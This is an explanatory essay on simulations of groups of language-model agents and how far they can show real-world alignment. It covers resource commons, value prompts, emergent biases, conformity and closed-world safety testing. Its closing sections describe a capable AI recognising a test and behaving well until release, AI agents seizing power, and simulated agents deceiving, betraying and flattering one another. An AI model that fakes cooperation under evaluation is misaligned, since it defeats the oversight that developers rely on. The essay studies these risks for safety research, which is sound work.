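The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents, all running on the same language model, privately choose how much to catch. The program then announces how much each one caught, the agents talk, and the fish multiply. A run lasts up to 12 months, and the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the lake with a pasture or a river.

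With GPT-4o, the resource lasted the full year in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). The rate was 46.7% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4 Turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 6.7% with the original GPT-4. With eight other models, the resource never lasted the year, and most of those models exhausted it in the first month.

When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents on the four best models from communicating, overuse rose by about 22%. The resource lasted four months longer on average when they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. They connect this improvement with the moral test of asking "what if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives the agents the answer to an arithmetic problem, so the improvement may have little to do with morality.

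The researchers also had four agents fish for three months before adding a fifth, which they told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then less each month as the others argued with it.

The agents in GovSim failed even as individuals, so it is not a clean example of good individuals forming a bad group. Asked on its own how much to take, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this question also kept the resource going for longer. Conversation partly corrected the agents' individual failures. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Current models would probably find the arithmetic easy, but they might still take too much.

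### A town with three factories

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the agents' values directly in CIVA, a more recent simulation described in *Human Values Matter*. They put 25 agents, all running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, in a town with three factories. Each agent starts with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses about 1 unit a day, and dies when it runs out.

Every day the agents write down their thoughts, exchange messages and choose what to do. They can pick a factory to work at, explore the town or pay to bring in a new resident. They can also give resources away, attack someone, or propose that one factory absorb another. They remember only the last three days.

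A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

output = C / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (n − 6)))

and divides it equally among its workers. The three capacities add up to 25. Suppose they are 10, 8 and 7, and that nine agents work at the first factory and eight at each of the others. At the first, exp(−0.9) is 0.41, so output is 10 / 1.41, or 7.1 units, and each worker gets 0.79. An agent that needs 1 unit a day loses 0.21 a day, so savings of 8 units last about 38 days. Workers at the other two factories get only 0.65 and 0.56. The whole town produces 16.8 units and needs about 25.

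Zhang and colleagues meant this formula to make agents gather in groups that are large enough to be productive but not overcrowded. With their settings, however, every extra worker lowers everyone's share. At the first factory, one worker would get 1.82 units, two would get 1.16 each, and three 0.96 each. Merging the factories helps far more than spreading out. A single factory with a capacity of 25 and 25 workers would produce 24.9 units, which is almost enough for everyone. But a merger takes cooperation, because agents have to pay into a fund to support it, and those at the other factory can pay to resist.

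The researchers set the agents' values, drawn from Schwartz's ten basic values, by adding a few sentences to the prompt. To emphasise benevolence, they told an agent to care for the people close to it. To remove a value, they told the agent to reject it, so an agent without benevolence was told to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on its own advantage. Their main measure of success is the average population during a run divided by the starting population, so a town that begins with 25 agents and averages 20 scores 0.8.

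When every agent had the same prompt, towns whose agents rejected benevolence or security soon collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Emphasising or rejecting conformity made almost no difference. Rejecting tradition led to a brief boom, apparently because agents were quicker to accept newcomers and try new arrangements.

### The margin before collapse

Some towns are close to collapse even when their populations look healthy. To measure how close, Zhang and colleagues started towns with between 3 and 33 agents, gave about half of the agents a value prompt, and recorded how populations of different sizes tended to change.

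The simulated towns had two population sizes at which they tended neither to grow nor to shrink. Around the larger one, a town that loses a few agents usually recovers. The smaller one is a tipping point, below which a town tends to shrink until no agents remain. The margin is the difference between the two, or roughly how many agents a town can lose before it is more likely to die out than recover.

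| Agents' values | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| No value prompt | 19.0 |
| About half reject tradition | 21.4 |
| About half reject power | 11.2 |
| About half reject benevolence | 5.4 |

A town that normally has 24 agents can usually recover from losing 18 of them if its margin is 19, but if its margin is 5.4, losing 6 is enough to send it towards collapse.

The result for benevolence is the most dramatic, but it is little evidence about whether good individuals can form bad groups, because testing agents individually would easily have identified the ones told to reject benevolence. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, GPT-4o scored 5.48 out of 6 for benevolence without a prompt and 1.21 when told to reject it.

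The result for power fits the claim better. Agents prompted to reject power were told to value equality, fairness and mutual respect, and such agents would pass most tests of individual agents. Yet the margin fell by two fifths. Judging from the logs, they seem to have had little incentive to expand the town because they opposed hierarchy so strongly.

The effects also depend on how many agents share a value, and they don't always change smoothly with that number. In towns that started with 15 agents, survival changed abruptly when about a quarter rejected benevolence, and when about three quarters emphasised power. The score was nearly twice as high when all agents emphasised benevolence as when three quarters did. A developer who tested a few selfish agents among many benevolent ones could therefore miss a collapse that a few more selfish agents would cause.

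The exact positions of these jumps are uncertain because each is based on three runs. If a surviving town scores 0.9 and a collapsed one 0.3, one extra collapse lowers the three-run average by 0.2. In the paper's appendix, the jump for benevolence is nearer to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5 read the logs and count seven kinds of behaviour, and they correlated each behaviour with each value prompt (r runs from −1 to 1). Emphasising power went with more betrayal and deception (both r = 0.87), but also with more cooperation (r = 0.67), perhaps because agents formed alliances against others. Emphasising benevolence went with more sycophancy (r = 0.79). One benevolent agent, short of money, wrote to another, "Your strength inspires me." So a value that almost everyone approves of can have side effects that a developer testing for kindness wouldn't look for.

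Benevolence also came with slightly lower output per agent, 1.2 units instead of 1.3. The difference could reflect more survivors sharing the same factory rather than kinder agents working less well. If the factories have merged, 19 workers get 1.29 units each and 21 get 1.18.

### How much depends on the setting

CIVA's built-in scarcity comes with an incentive for violence. The richer an attacker is relative to its target, the more likely the attack is to succeed. A successful attack eliminates the target and gives the attacker everything it had, while a failed attack has no effect. If two agents have 8 units each, the chance of success is one half, so an attack gains the attacker 4 units on average and risks nothing directly. Those 4 units would cover the daily shortage at the first factory for more than two weeks. An agent that cares only about its own survival therefore has a good reason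 to attack in this town, though it might act differently in a richer one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the town as a stress test and don't claim that their results extend to societies with plenty of resources or strong institutions. As they point out, scarcity can't explain the differences between conditions because it is the same in all of them, but it may still affect how large those differences are. Benevolence might matter much less in a town where failed attackers lost their savings.

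The prompts are a second weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt creates a temporary tendency, which may differ from a value that a model acquires in training. They also say they avoided role-playing instructions, yet their template tells every agent to stay fully in character and repeats this in capitals. Some agents may have been acting out how a selfish townsperson behaves in a story.

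Changing one value at a time is also hard. Schwartz's circle predicts which other values should shift with it, but in the researchers' checks only about half of those moved in the predicted direction, which is not clearly better than chance. "Removing benevolence" may therefore have changed the agents in ways the name doesn't suggest.

Finally, a language model labelled the behaviour. The researchers checked 30 of its labels by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small could easily miss a 5% error rate. GPT-5 may also apply the same criteria for flattery as GPT-4o. A compliment to an ally could be sycophancy or ordinary friendliness, depending on why the agent made it, and the log isn't enough to determine that.

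Zhang and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a model from Mistral and found similar patterns. A test of benevolence in towns of 100 agents gave the same result. The researchers don't expect the exact thresholds to hold for other models.

### Biases that single agents don't show

The CIVA researchers gave agents different values, but a group can also develop a preference that its members didn't start with. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with a naming game for 24 agents. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random and has each choose a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five rounds, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider group.

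The whole population usually settled on one letter within about 15 rounds per agent. Any letter would have worked equally well, but populations settled on some much more often than others, even when their members had shown no preference at the start.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. Agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time when their memory was empty, which is too close to half to count as a bias. They chose M 48.7% of the time in the second round and 56.3% in the third. The share rose in the third round because agents treated the letters differently once they had a history. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85% of cases, while agents that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q in only 45%. Once M was slightly more common, agents matched on it more often, which gave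 them a reason to keep choosing it.

Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not reveal this bias. Testing it with many different histories would, but the tester would need to know which histories a group is likely to produce.

Established conventions were sometimes easy to overturn. The researchers added agents that always chose the other letter and measured how many it took to convert everyone. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. These percentages are for older models, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2023 and 2024.

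Some of the same researchers later tested slightly newer models on words with social meaning. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B chose between two words after every possible history, then used those records to simulate large populations. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same individual preference between "her" and "his", but groups of two of the models settled on "her" and groups of the other two settled on "his".

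Group size also affected which word the agents settled on. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of runs ended with "African" in small populations, compared with 100% in large ones. A developer who tested ten agents could therefore get a different result from one who tested ten thousand. But agreeing on a word to win points is very different from treating people unfairly, and neither study shows that a group with such a bias would discriminate in a real task.

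### Did the agents already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions show something new about groups. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. The agents may have been reproducing research in their training data.

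The original researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that models asked how many players were in the game always answered two. If agents had repeated their first successful letter, different pairs would have got stuck on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Knowing the literature also wouldn't explain why the favoured letter differs between models.

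The reply makes a stronger case about bias than about agreement. Most of the models had at least some information that the game ends in agreement, but no published result shows that M should beat Q. Even if the bias came from training data, testing agents individually would still have missed it.

### Majorities that keep themselves in place

In the naming game, agents gain points for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that reward in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* and found that groups could still hold positions their members would otherwise reject. They gave 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, the program picked one agent, showed it what all the others thought, and asked for its opinion. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

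Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula:

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

P(A) is the probability that the agent chooses opinion A. The number m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

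Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 90% of agents already hold B, then m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. That is below the 10% who currently hold A, so A's share falls further. The group settles with about 96% holding B, even though every agent leans towards A.

If the leaning is stronger, say h = 0.5, an agent facing the same majority chooses A 23% of the time. The share of agents choosing A then grows until they are the majority. For β = 2, the group can keep a B majority only if h is below about 0.27.

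By this measure, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma 3 27B agents, compared with 60% for the Gemini model tested and 30% for the ChatGPT model. The researchers then added 35 agents that always gave the same opinion to a group of 50, and later removed them. On a question about gender identity, the group kept the added agents' opinion after they left. On renewable energy, it returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had joined and left.

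De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped groups misaligned, meaning that each group holds the opposite view to the one it would reach from an even split. That view need not be worse by human standards. If a model leans towards a harmful opinion, conformity could keep the group away from it. Their results show that a model's individual leaning may not predict what a group of its copies will say.

### Testing at several levels

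These studies support the argument that developers should assess alignment at more than one level. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that group tests are needed alongside single-agent tests. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also treat alignment as depending partly on how an organisation arranges its agents. They distinguish universal values, the values of a country or industry, and those of a particular organisation. They leave out individuals' values, which a complete assessment would have to include.

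Behaviour that passes a test at one level can cause harm at another. Suppose the five fishers agree to take 10 tons each and keep their word. They pass an individual test of honesty, and their cooperative passes an organisational test because the lake stays full of fish. But if they also dam the stream to keep their fish, a village below may have nothing to catch. Only a test that includes the village would detect this harm. Zeng and colleagues give a similar example, in which agents that manage a city's traffic put efficiency ahead of fairness and worsen inequality.

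Group tests cost more and are harder to interpret. CIVA reports 312 simulations that used about 1.3 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, but many conditions had only a few runs. A developer also can't test every combination of agents that might meet after release. Even so, the need for group tests is no longer hypothetical, because in August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR reported collective misconduct by hundreds of real AI agents.

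### Different values or different rules

Many group-level failures come from the rules of the environment, so the remedy may be a better institution rather than agents with different values. A limit of 10 tons per fisher saves the lake whether the fishers are generous or greedy, as long as someone enforces it. Piatti and colleagues note that people who share a resource often develop such rules themselves.

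The outcomes of the other simulations could also be changed without changing any agent's values. If an attacker in CIVA lost 8 units when an attack failed, an agent with 8 units would gain nothing on average by attacking another with 8 units. If the town began with one merged factory, the daily shortage would nearly disappear. In the opinion experiment, a designer could hide the count until every agent had answered, so there would be no majority to follow. The reinforcement learners that punished one another over berries also earned more once they had a shared rule, although they still preferred different colours.

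Defenders of better values can answer that institutions depend on the agents who run them. If the fishers vote on the limit and most of them want 12 tons, they will empty the lake while following the rule. If they have to report one another's catches, friends may agree to keep quiet. Rules also cover only the cases their writers thought of, and a capable agent with bad intentions will look for cases they missed. Good values would still guide an agent's behaviour in those cases, at least if it could work out the consequences.

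CIVA can't settle this dispute, because Zhang and colleagues changed the values and kept the rules fixed. A more informative experiment would vary both, running benevolent and selfish towns with and without a penalty for failed attacks. If the penalty saved the selfish towns, most of the damage would have come from the lack of a penalty. If selfish agents turned to fraud or let their neighbours starve, better rules alone would not have been enough.

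Researchers have begun to study institutions in groups of language models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim commons and cites recent work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. When agents govern themselves, changing the rules and changing the agents' values overlap as remedies, because the agents' values help determine which institutions they create. A developer who controls the environment can often change a rule more easily than retrain a model, and can check the effect by rerunning the simulation. Each agent's values matter more when agents from many companies interact and nobody sets the rules for all of them.

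## What a simulated society can show about the real one

A developer who changes a rule and reruns the simulation learns what the change does in that simulation. A 10-ton fishing limit saves the simulated lake, but a fisheries minister would need further reasons to expect it to save a real one.

### From the simulation to the world

Suppose a housing association wants an AI assistant to schedule repairs in its blocks of flats. The developers test it in a simulated block, where language models play forty tenants. In every simulated winter they include one quiet tenant, who reports that her heating has failed and never complains again. In 30 of 100 winters, the assistant attends to louder neighbours and leaves her without heating for more than two weeks. The developers might then argue as follows:

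1. The simulated tenants report faults, complain and give up as real tenants would, and the assistant behaves as it would in real use.
2. The simulated block contains everything that has much effect on who gets a repair.
3. Two weeks without heating is a good measure of the harm the association cares about.
4. Therefore, the assistant will also neglect quiet tenants in real blocks.

The developers could support the claim about behaviour by comparing the simulated tenants with the association's phone records, preferably records they hadn't used to build the simulation. The claim fails if real tenants are less patient or less clear than simulated ones. Such differences are common, and they can hide that training has achieved nothing. In one case, an assistant improved by 20 points with its simulated user, but real people noticed no difference.

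The claim about causes is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of causes. In a real block, a caretaker may notice that a flat is cold, or a storm may break ten boilers on the same night. The developers could add such causes one at a time and see whether the result changes, or check whether the simulation reproduces a past winter. CIVA, which builds in scarcity and makes violence easy, shows how much the choice of environment can affect the result.

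The measure can fail even if the rest of the simulation is accurate. For example, an assistant would pass the test if it sent an engineer on day 13 who looked at the boiler and left without fixing it. A measure also misled in a real case, when the shoppers rated two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. To check their measure, the developers could ask tenants which delays harmed them most and see whether it ranks those cases the same way.

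### Possible, explained and frequent

How well these claims must hold depends on the conclusion. The weakest conclusion is that a failure is possible. One simulated winter in which the assistant fails is enough to support it, even if the simulated tenants aren't typical, as long as the developers tested the same assistant they plan to release and a real tenant could plausibly send the same messages. A failure that occurred only because a simulated tenant wrote something no real tenant would write shows little about real blocks.

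A stronger conclusion is that a particular mechanism produces the failure. If the developers hide the number of complaints from the assistant and the neglect falls from 30 winters in 100 to 4, that is good evidence that counting complaints caused most of the neglect in the simulation. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends simulations for comparing candidate mechanisms in this way. In real blocks, though, the assistant might neglect people mainly because their phone numbers are out of date.

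The limitation Thomas Schelling saw in Sugarscape also applies to his own model of segregation. In that model, agents from two groups move house when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and even mild preferences can produce a sharply divided city. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Critics object that the model leaves out racist institutions and banks' refusal to lend in certain districts.

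The 30% figure can't support the strongest conclusion, that the failure will occur at a given rate, because the developers put a quiet tenant with broken heating into every simulated winter. If 2% of real blocks have such a tenant in a given winter, and the assistant neglects 30% of them, neglect will occur in 0.6% of blocks. If half of all blocks have one, it will occur in 15%. The simulation doesn't show how common such tenants are, and the 30% may itself depend on how loudly the other tenants complain.

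A claim that a system is safe is also a claim about how often it fails. If the assistant neglected nobody in 300 simulated winters, the developers could be 95% confident that it would neglect someone in fewer than about 1% of winters, because a 1% failure rate would produce 300 winters without a failure only 5% of the time. But this applies only to winters like the simulated ones, so a simulation is better for finding faults than for showing that there are none.

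Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They ask for progressively stronger checks as the goal moves from exploring what might happen, to explaining why it happens, to recommending a policy. Even for exploration, they want evidence that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random starting point.

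### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents are meant to behave like people. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective checks, and 15 of those 22 used nothing else. In a subjective check, someone judges whether the agents seem believable, or the researchers note that the outcome resembles a familiar social pattern, such as people with similar opinions clustering together.

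Twelve studies relied mainly on comparison with data from people, and four more used such data as supporting evidence. Some compared how far and how fast posts spread in the simulation and on Twitter or Reddit. Others repeated experiments such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. One study gave agents part of a person's Amazon purchase history and checked whether they went on to buy what the person had bought. (A single reader classified all 35 studies, so the exact counts could be slightly off.)

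Larooij and Törnberg argue that even comparisons with human data often test the wrong thing. The comparisons should test whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose, which they call operational validity. Researchers who simulate a social network to study its algorithm sometimes check whether the agents' posts read like human posts. But unless the algorithm responds to style, they should check whether the agents react to what they see and choose whom to follow the way people do.

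In OASIS, one of the better-tested simulations, researchers gave comments an initial like or dislike and measured whether agents followed it. The agents did so more strongly than people do, so the simulation reproduced the effect but would overestimate its size.

People have trusted traditional simulations either because they are realistic enough to compare with data or because, like Schelling's, they are so simple that anyone can see why the result follows. In an earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg doubt that societies of language models meet either standard, because they are hard to match to real people and too complicated for their results to be easily explained. This criticism seems right about explanation in general, but it matters less to a developer who only wants to find a failure in the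 language model that will be released.

### The case for simulated people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They discuss five problems, all of which they consider solvable:

- too little variety in the answers;
- errors about particular groups;
- a tendency to please the user;
- human-like results from mechanisms unlike those in people;
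- poor performance in unfamiliar situations.

The lack of variety shows in a game where two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. A learner that practised against the models would therefore learn to choose 18 or 19 and often miss the bonus against people.

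The strongest evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 study of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of each treatment's average effect had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, after adjustment for measurement error. The correlation was 0.84 for predictions by members of the public, 0.82 for GPT-3.5, and only 0.25 and −0.09 for two versions of GPT-3. The improvement across models supports the hope that better models will simulate people better. However, the study didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a researcher would most want to know in advance.

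That study prompted the model to predict how people would respond rather than to play one of them. Anthis and colleagues expect this approach to become more attractive as developers train models more heavily to be assistants, because a model's tendency to please can help it forecast instead of making a character it plays too agreeable.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies whose agents don't affect one another, such as the work on the agents built from interviews. The best results Anthis and colleagues cite are about people who answer questions separately. Even if each agent answers accurately alone, a society of them may not be accurate, because agents react to one another's errors. Anthis and colleagues also recommend current simulations only for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm.

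More recent results are mixed. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.915 between simulated and human effect sizes, with an experiment on 120 people, but advises researchers to include human participants when they study the extremes of a distribution. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recreates published experiments with agents as participants, and finds that current agents still fail to match human behaviour in specific ways. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims according to how much the agents' behaviour varies.

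Standards have also had little time to spread. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) counted 4,200 search results for such simulations from the first three months of 2026, though many will be passing mentions.

### Models that have read the answer

A language model may reproduce the result of a human experiment because it has read about the experiment, a problem called contamination or data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg raised this concern about the naming game. Contamination may also explain why Peng and colleagues' digital twins kept to the default option in a famous experiment but not in a new one.

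Contamination makes a simulation look most accurate on the results researchers are most likely to test it against. Suppose a team checks its agents on 20 experiments, 12 of which were described in the model's training data. If the agents get those 12 right and half of the other 8, they score 80%. The team might then trust them on new questions, which they get right only half the time. Comparing a simulation with familiar social patterns carries the same risk, and this was the main check in 14 of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed.

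The obvious remedy is to test the agents on results that did not exist when the model was trained. Anthis and colleagues found three studies that did this with new or unpublished data. They also encourage researchers to publish the simulation's predictions, along with forecasts from human experts, before collecting the human data. Publishing first would prevent researchers from reporting only the successes, and the forecasts would show whether the simulation predicted anything the experts did not.

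Contamination is less of a problem when the purpose is to test an AI system. If the assistant neglects quiet tenants because it has read about landlords who do so, the tenants will still be cold. A developer would need to know the cause to fix the neglect, but could treat it as a real failure either way.

### Results that depend on a bullet point

Ye and colleagues show how much a small change in wording can matter. They had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. The researchers gave each agent a strategic persona that wanted to earn as much as possible. They wrote the persona in plain prose, as a descriptive bullet list or as a table, and ran each version 30 times with GPT-5.2.

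Against an opponent that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose. An agent facing such an opponent gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so this is the largest difference possible, and it means the agents with the prose cooperated practically every time and those with the table practically never. When two agents with the same kind of persona played each other, those with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the prose. A researcher who wrote in prose would therefore conclude that strategic agents learn to cooperate, which is the opposite of what they would conclude if they had used bullet points.

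The same change in wording made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A team that tested only DeepSeek would think the wording harmless, and even checking a result with a second model may not be enough.

Other choices mattered much less. Changing how the game's history appeared in the prompt usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, the number of past posts agents remembered had no significant effect on whether they interacted mainly with others who shared their view. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interactions with like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%.

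The network also became more divided when the researchers started with more connections between like-minded agents. Ye and colleagues don't count this as a flaw, because real networks also vary in how many like-minded people are connected, so the result can be used to work out which networks a conclusion applies to. It would be a flaw if agents cooperated less because their descriptions were written in bullet points, since the format of a description doesn't change how real people cooperate.

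Repeating a simulation with different wording often costs little. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents with ten interactions each per step, for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. With 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, a run would have cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices of June 2025, and 30 runs about $150. Realistic prompts are much longer and better models cost more, but it is still hard to defend relying on a single run. Most of the studies did so, according to the earlier version of the review.

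### When one model plays every part

In many simulations, models from the same family play the assistant, the people around it and the judge. Larooij and Törnberg criticise using language models to judge whether other models seem realistic, because the judge may favour text like its own.

Suppose all the models in the housing simulation treat a warm apology as good service. The assistant apologises instead of sending an engineer, the simulated tenant replies that she understands, and the judge awards 9 out of 10. All three responses come from the same mistake, but the developers could take them for three separate pieces of evidence that the assistant works well.

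If each of three independent judges overlooks a fault 20% of the time, all three will overlook it 0.8% of the time. If they share a single blind spot, that rises to 20%, and adding more judges from the same family won't help.

Using models from several companies reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it, because the companies train on much of the same text and all train their models to be polite. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from different companies, were almost equally sensitive to the bullet points. People should therefore check at least a sample of the results, especially the cases that every model rated highly.

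### Raising or testing an AI in a closed world

*CERN for AGI* (Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing an advanced AI before its release in a virtual city that copies the real world as closely as possible. Language models would play the city's "digital citizens", with personalities based on psychological theory, and developers would watch how the AI behaves among them and correct it. The proposal is a theoretical framework without experiments. It draws on ten theories and methods, chosen from more than 200 in fields including sociology, economics and physics. The researchers acknowledge that real societies are unpredictable, which limits how well any such city could copy one.

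Jacob Cannell proposed nearly the opposite approach in a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. AIs would grow up inside a "simbox", a closed simulated world whose inhabitants know nothing of the world outside. The simulated world might resemble a period of history before computers, so its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect they were programs. Developers would compare different AI designs to see which ones came to care about others, then use the best design for the AI they released.

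Closed worlds are useful because some behaviour is too dangerous to test anywhere else. Nobody can responsibly give an AI control of a real power grid to see whether it would hand control back. In a closed world, developers can run that test a thousand times, varying the rulers, rivals and chances of getting caught. They can also run the world for simulated decades to watch for slow changes, or restart it from just before a betrayal to find out what would have prevented it. If an AI seizes power when it believes the opportunity is real, developers learn something important without anyone getting hurt.

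The two proposals have opposite weaknesses. A copy of the modern world resembles the place where the AI will work, but an AI that knows about computers can look for signs that the city is fake. An AI from a world without computers may not suspect anything, but it isn't the AI that people want to use. It couldn't have learned from the internet, where today's language models get most of their abilities and also learn about simulations, AI companies and safety tests.

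A defender of the simbox can answer that the developers would be testing a design and a way of raising an AI, not one particular AI. That would be enough if the same design reliably produced the same values in both worlds. But the later AI would learn different things and have different opportunities, which could change its values. The developers would therefore have to test the later AI again, and it could recognise that it was being tested.

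### An AI that recognises the test

The main objection to all such tests is that a capable AI might realise it is being tested and behave well until it is released. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence about what it will do later.

Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that their AI is only pretending to be cooperative. A cooperative AI always passes the test. A pretender passes if it recognises the test and fails otherwise.

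| Chance that a pretender recognises the test | Chance that an AI that passes is a pretender |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a pretender nearly always recognises the test, a pass barely changes the developers' estimate. More tests help only if each one is a new chance to fool the pretender. A pretender with a 90% chance of recognising each of 20 unrelated tests would pass them all only 12% of the time, and the chance that an AI with a perfect record was pretending would fall to 1.3%. But if all 20 tests take place in the same virtual city, the AI may recognise them all by the same odd detail, and the last 19 would add almost no evidence.

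Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that leading models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In some experiments, models could also tell records of tests from records of ordinary use far more often than chance. A model may notice a test without behaving better because of it, and it may recognise a test without writing so. But when some researchers made the signs of a test less obvious or interfered with models' internal representation of being tested, the models behaved worse.

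Recognizing the simulation can also make an AI look worse than it is. A model that treats the virtual city as a game may rob its bank, although it would never help with a real robbery. Bad results therefore need checking too, for example by testing whether the AI still misbehaves in a more realistic scene.

Simulated people could cause a similar problem. Anthis and colleagues warn that a model might work out which result the researchers hope for and produce it. They also warn that it might simulate people accurately while researchers are checking it and less accurately once they rely on it. If language models play the citizens of a test world, developers would have to worry whether the citizens, too, had recognised the test.

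Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, with the same tools, interruptions and untidy files. They can compare an AI's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar ordinary work, though ordinary work rarely includes opportunities for serious harm, such as seizing a power grid. They can also study the model's internal workings for signs that it thinks the situation is a test. Even with a simulated world, developers still need to watch an AI after release, when it first meets opportunities that it has good reason to believe are real.
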